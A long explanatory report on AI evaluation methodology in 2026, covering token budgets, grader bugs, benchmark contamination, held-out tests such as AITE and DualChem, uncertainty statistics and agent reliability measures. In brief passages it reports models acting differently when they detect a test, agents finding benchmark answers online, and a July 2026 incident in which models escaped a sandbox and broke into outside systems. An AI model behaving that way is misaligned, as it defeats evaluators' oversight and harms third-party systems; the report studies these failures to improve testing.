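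The evaluator can get the first comparison from the second without a separate run. Because neither model knows its budget, a trial under the higher limit proceeds just as it would have under the lower one until the tokens run out. It is enough to record how many tokens each trial had used when it succeeded, and then to calculate for any budget *t*

score(*t*) = (number of trials solved with *t* tokens or fewer) ÷ (total number of trials)

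McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves in essentially this way and recommend publishing the whole curve instead of a single score. The shortcut fails if the scaffold discloses the budget to the model, as it did in *APEX-Accounting*, because a model may work differently when told that time is short.

Such reversals also occur in real tests. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the highest-scoring model changed with the token budget on all three of its benchmarks, although at least one reversal was small enough to be due to chance.

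### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator repeats a test with a setting changed to see whether the conclusion holds, as in the second run of the example. The draft recommends such analyses under Practice 2.1. One reason, given in its advice on statistics and quoted in the Princeton letter, is that the usual analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". A confidence interval based on 200 tasks reflects the choice of tasks and chance variation between trials, so it would be just as narrow if the prompt had handicapped one of the models.

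Testing every combination of two models, three prompts, three scaffolds and three budgets on the 200 tasks requires 10,800 trials. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline requires 2,800. The evaluator can also test every combination at only the highest budget and calculate the results for the lower budgets from those runs. This requires 3,600 trials, though they are the most expensive ones.

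Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models under four scaffolds on τ-bench, the customer service test. The scaffold that adds worked examples to the prompt was among the best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second-worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-4o ranked anywhere from joint first to last depending on the scaffold. The comparison used only 15 tasks with one trial each, and Sonnet usually led Haiku by a single task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can use one scaffold for all the models and limit the conclusion to that scaffold, or they can vary both models and scaffolds and report how often the models' ranking changes.

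The Princeton researchers wanted CAISI to make reliability a fifth design principle. They proposed that evaluators run each task several times, reword instructions, reorder the fields in the data and simulate server errors. In their tests, agents often coped with server errors but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. An evaluator who can run only one sensitivity analysis on a chatbot should therefore probably reword the prompt. For an agent that works for hours, varying the token budget is a better choice.

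### Code, tracking and bugs

Practice 2.2 concerns the evaluation code. The international guide recommends numbering versions so that 1.0.0 becomes 2.0.0 after a major redesign, 1.1.0 after an addition and 1.0.1 after a bug fix. These numbers make it possible to trace a score to the code that produced it, but they don't reliably show how much a change affects scores. Fixing a bug in the CVE-Bench grader, for example, had a large effect.

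The guide also advises evaluators to write the prompt, scaffold and grader as separate parts, so that they can replace one without changing the others. Shared software such as Inspect makes this easier and saves each team from writing its own code for calling models and keeping logs. Shared software can still have gaps. For example, Starace had to modify Inspect before Google's Gemini could use its search function together with other tools, and anyone repeating the test would also need that change.

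Under Practice 2.3, evaluators start with small runs and move to the full benchmark once these work. They keep complete logs of the model's work and, if a language model does the grading, of the grader's work too. Each log should include the settings and be labeled as debugging, tuning or final testing. Without labels, evaluators can easily report the best of several runs as if it had been the only one.

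Evaluators also need a rule for which trials to rerun. Starace's script reran trials that had crashed or never started, but not those that gave wrong answers. Rerunning wrong answers too would make the score something like pass@3.

Practice 2.4 covers finding bugs, largely by reading transcripts. The international guide lists cheating, misread instructions, formatting errors and refusals among the common problems. It also says that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and that a model may detect this without mentioning it.

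Some bugs appear only when two working parts are used together. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds gave agents a copy of Node, which runs JavaScript code, that was different from the grader's. In 13 trials the agent used its copy to rebuild a component, and the grader then crashed. The grader was the same for every model and scaffold, as the international guide requires, but it still put those two scaffolds at a disadvantage.

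Grading errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. The Princeton researchers asked agents how confident they were and compared that confidence with the results. If the stored answer is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task looks overconfident. When the researchers removed the τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's self-assessment looked better.

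Evaluators are more likely to look for a bug when a score surprises them, and a low score for a strong model usually does. A bug that raises a score to about the expected level can go unnoticed. Evaluators should therefore run the same checks whatever the result, including reading some transcripts of successful trials.

Sometimes an evaluator finds a bug and can't fully fix it. In Starace's experiment, the defect in the software connecting the scaffolds to one provider's models interrupted about a fifth of Opus 4.7's trials on the harder questions under the two structured scaffolds. He published the results in three ways: counting interrupted trials as failures, leaving them out, and including only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once. Leaving the interrupted trials out widened the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffold from 14 points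 to 28 on the harder questions, but narrowed it from 13 points to 3 on the easier ones. Neither version is clearly right, because long attempts at difficult questions may have been more likely to crash.

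## January to October 2026: keeping test answers away from models

Transcripts usually show signs of a broken grader, but a model that learned the answers in training may write much the same transcript as one that worked them out. Evaluators therefore have to deal with contamination before the test starts. The draft lists contamination risk as point 4c of Practice 1.2, on choosing a benchmark, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's letter. Contamination also matters when evaluators set the protocol. Smith reported that CAISI considers internet access a particularly consequential decision at that stage because it can introduce contamination.

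Test answers can appear in a model's training data, or the model can find them during the test. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to keep the questions, the answers or both private, and to switch off internet access where the task doesn't need it.

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) split the training route into four, which makes five routes in total, and argue that a private test set closes only one of them.

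| Route | What reaches the model | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, perhaps reworded or translated | Websites copy a public quiz question | Private items |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | A private genetics test draws on published case reports | Unpublished sources, or questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | A model "predicts" a gene discovery that its training data already reports | Questions whose outcome is unknown at the training cutoff |
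| Distributional | The pattern the items follow | A new word problem uses a familiar template | Altered names, numbers and details, with both scores reported |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the benchmark online | Isolation and transcript review |

Whether prior exposure counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. If Missouri wants a model that knows its food assistance manual, having the manual in the training data is a benefit. The same exposure would spoil a test of whether a model can work out the right decision from a manual it has never read.

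### What memorized items do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and a model can truly solve 60% of them, or 300. It has also memorized the answers to 15%, or 75 items. If those 75 are a random selection, the model would have solved 45 of them anyway, so memorization adds 30 correct answers and the model scores 330 out of 500. With *p* for the true ability and *c* for the memorized share,

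measured score = *p* + *c* × (1 − *p*) = 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.66

The standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 500), or about 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 62% to 70%, which excludes the true figure of 60%. A larger benchmark with the same memorized share doesn't help. With 5,000 items, the interval narrows to about 65% to 67%, and the evaluator is more confident in a score that is still 6 points too high. Drawing other items of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model would have memorized some of those too.

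The 6 points depend on the memorized items being a random selection. The score would still be 60% if the model had memorized only items it could already solve, and 75% if it had memorized only items it would otherwise fail.

Memorization also distorts comparisons, because it helps weak models more. With 15% of the items memorized, a model that truly solves 30% gains 10.5 points, while one that solves 90% gains only 1.5. An uncontaminated model that truly solves 64% would rank below the model in the example.

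An evaluator who knew *c* could recover the true ability as (0.66 − 0.15) ÷ 0.85 = 0.60, but published estimates of contamination vary too widely to supply *c*. A 2024 study found levels of up to 91.8%, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). The company NE2NE put the rate at 57.3% across 17 models and 18 benchmarks, IT Brief New Zealand reported. That analysis covered 4,590 model-question pairs, or only 15 questions per benchmark if NE2NE spread them evenly. Such rates depend heavily on what researchers count as contamination and how well their detection method works.

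### How evaluators look for leaked items

The oldest method is to search for text that appears in both the benchmark and the training data. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026). Small changes defeat such a search. For example, a web page that asks which planet has the shortest day but lists the answer options in a different order may share no run of 13 words with the original. In a 2023 experiment cited by Angulo and colleagues, a fairly small model trained on reworded test items matched GPT-4's performance, and the overlap filters missed the rewording. Text matching also has trouble with translated items, according to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026). The search also requires the training data, which most developers don't share, so an outside evaluator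 usually can't do it.

Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, to every file. Model developers can then exclude any document that contains it from their training data, and an evaluator can give a model the start of the string and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the model almost certainly trained on a file that contained the string. A failed test is only weak evidence that the model never saw the questions, because it may have seen the string without memorizing it, or a website may have copied the questions and left the string out.

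Other methods look for signs of memorization in the model's behavior. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models:

- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether the model finds the benchmark's text more predictable than similar text it has never seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does without unseen text and has a second model write the comparison text.
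- CoDeC shows the model one benchmark item before another. An example normally makes a model more confident about the next item, so CoDeC treats a frequent loss of confidence as a sign of contamination.

Together the methods were right in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%. One part of the experiment paired four sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, with eight collections of text, half of which the models had trained on. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of these 32 cases and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC labeled all 32 as contaminated, so it was right in 16.

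LLM Dataset Inference works only if the unseen text is the same kind as the benchmark. When the two differed, the difference produced a false sign of memorization. The final comparison also used at least 1,000 texts, twice the size of the benchmark in the example above. All three methods need the probabilities the model assigns to words, which many commercial services don't provide, and the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant can erase the signal, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Zarzecki and colleagues concluded that disclosure of the training data is still the most reliable evidence.

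An evaluator without such access can rewrite the items. If the model in the example had only memorized the original wording, it would score about 60% on rewritten versions, 6 points below its score on the originals. The difference between two separate scores on 500 items has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 6-point gap is only just convincing. Comparing the results item by item helps. Scores can also drop because the rewriting made problems harder, for example by using larger numbers or adding an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to fix the rules for rewriting before they see any scores, and to treat a clear gap as evidence of contamination but not proof. A small gap doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that trained on many versions of an item may also answer a new one correctly.

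Evaluators can also write items after the model's training cutoff. This rules out direct copies, but the model may still have read the source documents or practiced on hundreds of similar problems. Later models may see the items themselves, because copies of a new benchmark spread quickly through websites and other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access may reach later models, for example when developers train a model on another model's outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test that finds no contamination today can't guarantee that the next model will be clean.

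Evaluators will therefore often not know whether a score is contaminated. Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form for each score, with "unknown" as a valid answer. They also had two outside coders review 41 documents, about half from AI organizations and the rest evaluation papers. None of the documents addressed all five routes. The coders agreed only weakly (a median of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), mostly because they disagreed about when a route was relevant. The categories may be too hard to apply consistently in a standard form.

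### Internet access during the test

Internet access has legitimate uses. An agent that repairs software may need to download packages, and a model that answers questions about food assistance would probably search the web in real use. Removing access reduces contamination but makes the test less like the real task, so two of the draft's concerns, contamination and external validity, conflict.

The size of the problem depends on the benchmark. Hugging Face's *HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) reported that anyone can retrieve about 3% of benchmark questions directly from public sources, and that performance drops by 15% without this leakage. Since 3% of the questions can change a score by at most 3 points, the 15% must be either a drop on the leaked questions alone or a relative fall from a low score. The 15% that Scale AI found when it blocked a website hosting many benchmarks also needs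 careful interpretation. CAISI's 2025 review found smaller effects on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

An evaluator can limit internet access without removing it entirely by installing packages in advance, allowing only the sites that the task requires, or supplying a saved collection of web pages. Blocking a list of sites is weaker, because solutions also turn up on personal blogs and in copies of the benchmark. If the real task needs open web search, the evaluator can run the test with and without it, then read the transcripts of the items that the model solved only with search to see whether it did legitimate research or copied an answer.

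CAISI wants evaluators to state their rules in the prompt, but Angulo and colleagues don't count a prompt that forbids looking up answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the model being tested obeys it. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a hacking benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into outside systems.

A benchmark can be clean in one run and contaminated in the next, so its developers can't certify it once for everyone. Each evaluator has to record whether the model had internet access and whether anyone checked the transcripts. This matches the draft's advice to document settings, but it is more than most evaluators did in 2025, when CAISI itself had lost track of the usual internet setting for SWE-bench Verified.

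### AITE: tests on data that NIST keeps

To address contamination in training data, NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program separate from CAISI, in July 2026. Organizations give NIST a useful task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and developers submit models for testing on it. NIST keeps the data inaccessible to the public and developers, and publishes the scores. NIST plans to expand the program to hundreds of tests in four phases, according to its road map (NIST, 2026).

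The first tests are for vision-language models, which take both images and text. By August, NIST had published results for one unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025.

| Test | Task | Trials | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Judge from an image of electrical measurements whether a tiny semiconductor device has formed no dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
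| Human genome variants | Decide whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of DNA data | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety events | Decide from three video frames whether an emergency is taking place | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

NIST dates the data for the genome and public safety tests to April 2026, and the public safety videos are scripted scenes. The model therefore can't have learned the answers by training on either set of images.

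The genome test in NIST's *AITE Test Results* averages the error rates for wrongly accepting a faulty list and wrongly rejecting a correct one. The example model did worse than a model that gave the same answer every time, which would score 0.5.

The public safety result is more puzzling. In NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), the specification for the test, a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a missed event, and real events make up 1% of cases. These choices lead to

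detection cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

With at most 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the cost, so a result of 0.069 means that the model missed about 7% of the events and raised no false alarms. That would be impressive for a model that failed the genome test. NIST's scoring may instead differ from the specification, perhaps with the two costs swapped. Missing an emergency does seem worse than having a dispatcher check three pictures unnecessarily. With the costs swapped, the multiplier would be about 5 and the model could have raised some false alarms.

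Outsiders can't settle this because they can't rerun the test. With public benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues could read the tasks, run the graders and find the faults themselves. Only NIST and the organizations that supplied the data can do this for AITE. Publishing the specifications helps, since anyone can question the weights. NIST could resolve this case by also publishing the miss and false-alarm rates, which would not reveal any images.

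NIST's *FAQs* for the program also warn against expecting results on the current small set of tests to carry over to new data and tasks. Sequestering a test makes it a cleaner measure of its task but doesn't make the task more representative.

### DualChem and the developers' servers

DualChem, the 600-question chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released with CAISI in October 2026, also depends on held-out questions. They cover dual-use chemistry, such as synthesis procedures that could yield either a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so it was essential that no model had seen these questions. Keeping them private may also avoid drawing attention to risky procedures.

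Besides accuracy, Scale looked at how models treat risk. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts, and they answered most questions even when they identified a possible dual use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Outsiders can do little to check these results. The best model's accuracy of about 67% could reflect hard questions or mistakes in the answer key. If the key had the same error rate as the one for BIRD, the database benchmark, even a chemist who answered every question correctly would score only about 88%.

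Running a test can also expose its questions. An evaluator can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, without sending the questions to anyone. A closed model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so the evaluator has to send every question there. Running DualChem once sends 600 questions to the provider of each closed model. The evaluator doesn't have to send the answer key, but a developer that kept the questions could have experts or a stronger model write the answers. If the evaluator uses a commercial model as the grader, the reference answers usually go to that model's provider too.

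Whether test material reaches training data depends on what the provider stores and how it may use it. According to the International Network, data retention varies between providers. A contract that forbids storage and training would remove most of the risk if the provider kept to it. FedScoop's report doesn't include the terms under which Scale queried the roughly 30 models. AITE has the same weakness. NIST promises to protect submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material that is not secret. But under the FAQs, a model only has to work with the program's interface, so it may not have to run on NIST's machines. If it can run on the developer's machines, the images leave NIST's control in the first trial.

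The questions in DualChem were new to the models that Scale tested in October, but they may not be new to later models. One precaution is to split a held-out benchmark in half at random and never send one of the halves to an outside server. If a later model does clearly better on the half that earlier tests exposed, those questions have probably leaked. The check is crude at this size, because with 300 questions in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 8 points.

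## February to November 2026: uncertainty and repeated runs

Even when no model has seen the test items, a score depends partly on chance. A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and it might have scored better on a different set of tasks. Under Practice 3.1, evaluators estimate how much chance could have changed a result and report a standard error or a confidence interval. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers did so before 2025.

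A standard error is roughly how far a score would typically move if the evaluator repeated the measurement. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The size of both depends on whether the repeat would use the same tasks or new ones of the same kind. According to the letter from Princeton University, CAISI treats the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of tasks in the draft as two sources of variation that add together. The advice draws on NIST's Technical Note 1900, a general framework for expressing the uncertainty of measurements.

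### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published a fuller treatment of uncertainty, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). Three of its six authors had listed measuring uncertainty among CAISI's open questions. The report separates repetition for benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed and only the model's answers can vary, from repetition for generalized accuracy, where the items vary too.

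Each quantity has its own standard error. Suppose an evaluator runs *n* tasks with *k* trials each. Let *m* be the share of trials that the model passes on a given task, *M* the average of *m* over all tasks, and *v* the variance among the trials on one task. If the tasks and trials are independent, the usual formulas are

standard error of benchmark accuracy = (1 ÷ *n*) × √(sum of *v* over all tasks ÷ *k*)

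standard error of generalized accuracy = √(sum of (*m* − *M*)² over all tasks ÷ (*n* × (*n* − 1)))

The second formula is the standard deviation of the task averages divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The randomness of the answers spreads out the task averages, so this formula already includes it, and an evaluator shouldn't add the first error.

Suppose two agents each score 70% on 100 tasks with five trials per task. Agent A solves the same 70 tasks on every trial and never solves the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task on each trial.

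| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Standard error of benchmark accuracy | 0 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error of generalized accuracy | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Tasks solved at least once in five trials | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks solved in most of the five trials | 70% | 84% |
| Tasks solved five times out of five | 70% | 17% |

If the evaluator repeats the test on the same tasks, A gets exactly 70% again, so its first standard error is zero. On 100 new tasks, A might solve 65 or 75, and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 4.6 points. Every task is equally hard for B, so its 500 trials are like tosses of the same weighted coin. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or 2.0 points, whether the tasks are the same or new.

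B's generalized accuracy is therefore known more precisely, with an interval of 66% to 74%, compared with 61% to 79% for A. But most people would rather depend on A, because its failures are predictable. A small standard error means that the evaluator has estimated the average precisely, not that the agent is consistent.

With one trial per task, the two agents would look the same. Each would pass about 70 tasks and fail about 30, and the second formula would give 4.6 points for both.

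### Where the usual calculation goes wrong

Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of all the results by the square root of the number of questions. An online summary of AI 800-3, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, calls this the simple average method. It gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, though extra trials on each question can narrow them. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy are too wide. For agent A, the method gives a standard error of 4.6 points, but the correct figure for benchmark accuracy is zero.

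Confusing benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy can also change the outcome of a comparison, because, as NIST points out, two models may differ significantly in the first but not in the second. Suppose a third agent, C, always solves the same 64 tasks, 60 of which A also solves. A is certainly better on this benchmark, by 6 points, and would be again on a rerun. But A's lead is the difference between 10 tasks that only A solves and 4 that only C solves. As an estimate for tasks of this kind in general, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the interval runs from about −1 to 13. An evaluator can therefore put A first on a leaderboard for this one test, but has only modest evidence for recommending A to a buyer.

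Intervals for generalized accuracy are often wider than the score gaps that people discuss. GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, has 198 items. If a model gets 80% of them right with one trial each, the interval is about 74% to 86%. Three of the six GPQA scores in CAISI's December 2025 table lie between 78.8% and 81.3%, a much narrower range than that interval. Comparing two models question by question, as with A and C, usually narrows the interval, but it requires both models' results on each item.

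### Generalized linear mixed models

Keller and colleagues also propose a less familiar method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Researchers in other fields use GLMMs routinely, but AI evaluators seldom do. A GLMM describes each result as the product of a few underlying quantities and estimates all of them together. In a simple version, each language model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance *p* of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

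log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1, a 73% chance at difficulty 0, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2.

The evaluator fits this to the results of every trial of every model on every question. The models' abilities are ordinary unknowns. The questions' difficulties are "random effects", which means that the evaluator treats them as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. "Mixed" refers to this combination. To get a model's generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages its chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark has.

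The method is more precise because the assumed curve adds information that the simpler formulas don't use. Keller and colleagues tested it on simulated results, where they knew the true accuracy, and on real results from 22 leading language models. The three real benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

The methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. In NIST's chart for GPQA-Diamond, the simple average produced the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Running several trials per question and using the formula above narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. All these intervals were wider than correctly calculated intervals for benchmark accuracy, because they account for the choice of questions.

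A GLMM also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, the two kinds of variation that distinguish agents A and B. The models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether an argument is logically valid). Results on the table problems resembled agent A's, with steadier answers to each question and larger differences between questions. Results on the logic problems were closer to agent B's. A developer could therefore look for the particular table problems that a model gets wrong. On the logic problems, taking the majority answer from several attempts would probably help more, as it does for B.

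The estimated difficulties can reveal problems in the benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were harder for the models than the physics or biology questions. The typical question that its writer had labeled "expert" was about as hard for the models as one labeled hard for undergraduates. NIST suggests that models and people may find different questions hard, or that the writers' labels may have been wrong even for people.

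All this depends on the assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, and that difficulties follow a bell curve. An agent like A, which either always passes or always fails a task, fits such a curve badly. Evaluators can check some of this by comparing the fitted statistical model with the results, and NIST says doing so can expose flaws in a benchmark's design. The comparison can't show that the questions represent the wider population. GPQA-Diamond, for example, contains questions that experts answered correctly and most other people did not, and it is hard to say what population such a selection represents. The simpler formula for generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions are representative, so this problem is no reason to prefer it. When an evaluator doubts the bell curve, the simpler formula is safer, but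 it gives a wider interval.

Neither standard error accounts for grading mistakes. For benchmarks that a language model grades, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of human grades to correct a large set of automatic ones. Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers, one per question, and passes 75%. Experts regrade a random 100 of them, fail six that the model passed, and pass two that it failed. The model's pass rate on the sample was 4 points too high, so the corrected score is 71%. The correction adds uncertainty because it is based on only eight disagreements, so the 95% interval is about 65% to 77%. Without the human grades, the evaluator would have reported 75% with an interval of 72% to 78%, which excludes the corrected score.

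### The case for reliability

The Princeton researchers accept the draft's account of the two sources of variation, but object that evaluators use it only to describe average accuracy. In their letter of 31 March 2026, they asked CAISI to give reliability the same standing as capability throughout the nine practices. They pointed out that NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI, and defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions.

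The letter is based on a study by the same group, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
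| Consistency | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in a similar order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and the number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated server and tool errors, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool names, relative to normal accuracy |
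| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether an agent that is 80% confident succeeds 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close the stated confidence is to the actual outcome of each task |
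| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers leave out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still score high.

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the example of A and B. For a task that the agent passes in a share *m* of its runs, it is

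outcome consistency = (2*m* − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. Agent A scores 1, since every *m* is 0 or 1. Agent B, with a true success rate of 0.7 on every task, should score 0.16. With only five runs, however, B's measured score would average about 0.33, because an unsteady agent will sometimes pass or fail all five by chance. More runs would reduce this bias. The measure isn't fully separate from accuracy either. An agent with a 90% chance on every task scores 0.64, so some rise in consistency is to be expected as models improve.

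The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 τ-bench tasks with errors. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. They then had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, injected faults into 20% of calls to servers and tools, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model searched the transcripts for broken rules.

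The letter reported on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with over 500 benchmark runs. The later conference paper covers 15 models, the newest from May 2026, and also concludes that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The dimensions did not all improve together. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but almost all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. The most recent models also broke fewer rules on that benchmark, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

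Discrimination may be the most practical of these measures for someone who deploys an agent. If an agent were less confident about the tasks it fails, a company could have staff check only the low-confidence ones. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the failures, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve much, and it got worse in some of the latest models. CAISI left such self-ratings out of the draft, and the Princeton researchers asked CAISI to include them.

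### How strong the evidence is

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Other researchers might reasonably choose other measures. They also set the temperature to zero, which removes one source of randomness, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than the study suggests.

Some results also depend on details of the tests. The researchers found that agents coped well with technical faults, and their pseudocode shows one possible reason. When the test software injects a fault, it retries the call up to three times before passing the failure to the agent, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If 20% of calls are given a fault, about 2% (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent as failures. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would see no failures in about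 two-thirds of its tasks. If the actual code works the same way, high scores for handling faults are weak evidence that agents would cope with an unstable service.

Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the question, because the software removed only formatting debris and very short outputs. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording that was meant to be equivalent mentions both France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. Other rewordings could leave out a detail that the agent needs, which would make the agent look more sensitive to phrasing than it is.

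The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks. If an agent like A scores 70% on 26 tasks, the standard error of its generalized accuracy is 9 points, so differences between individual models on τ-bench mean little. The low consistency across 15 models and both benchmarks is much stronger evidence, particularly since five runs tend to make an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is.

Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that measuring reliability is unnecessary because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but answer that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. The example of A and B supports them, since an agent with 70% accuracy could always solve 70% of tasks or only 17%. They also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different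 ideas each time, so its evaluator can leave consistency out.

### Should trials be optional?

According to the Princeton University letter, CAISI lists the number of trials per test item among the draft's scoring settings and presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The International Network takes much the same view and advises evaluators to balance the number of trials against their budget and document the choice. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

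If the goal is to measure average accuracy, CAISI's approach is sound, and it often favors fewer trials per task. Suppose an agent lies halfway between A and B, so that half the variation in its results comes from differences between tasks and half from randomness within them. At an average of 70%, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
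| 100 | 1 | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

Running the 100 tasks 50 times each instead of five takes ten times as many trials and hardly improves the estimate of generalized accuracy. If the benchmark is large enough, running 500 different tasks once each is a much better use of 500 trials than running 100 tasks five times each.

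But with one trial per task, nobody can tell where the agent lies between A and B. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can be trusted with the same request every day needs repeated trials, and a more precise average doesn't replace them. Nor do the sensitivity analyses that the draft recommends, because a single run under each of several prompts can't separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

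Only two trials per task are needed to tell A from B, since A's two results always agree and B's agree on about 58% of tasks. Half the disagreement rate is an estimate of the average variance within a task. An evaluator with a limited budget could repeat a random subset of the benchmark and still learn roughly how consistent the agent is.

The full Princeton protocol costs much more. One run of Claude Opus 5 through the 230 questions of Public Benefits Bench costs about $900. Five runs would cost about $4,500, and five more with reworded questions would raise the total to about $9,000, not including tests with faults or altered data. That is a lot for a state agency choosing a chatbot, but small compared with the cost of giving residents wrong advice about their benefits.

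A few repeated runs also can't prove much about a single critical task. If an agent passes a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, using a one-sided 95% limit. To be equally confident that the rate is above 99%, an evaluator would need 299 passes in a row. Five runs per task can measure how consistent an agent is across many tasks, but a hospital or bank with one procedure that must not fail needs a test built around that procedure.

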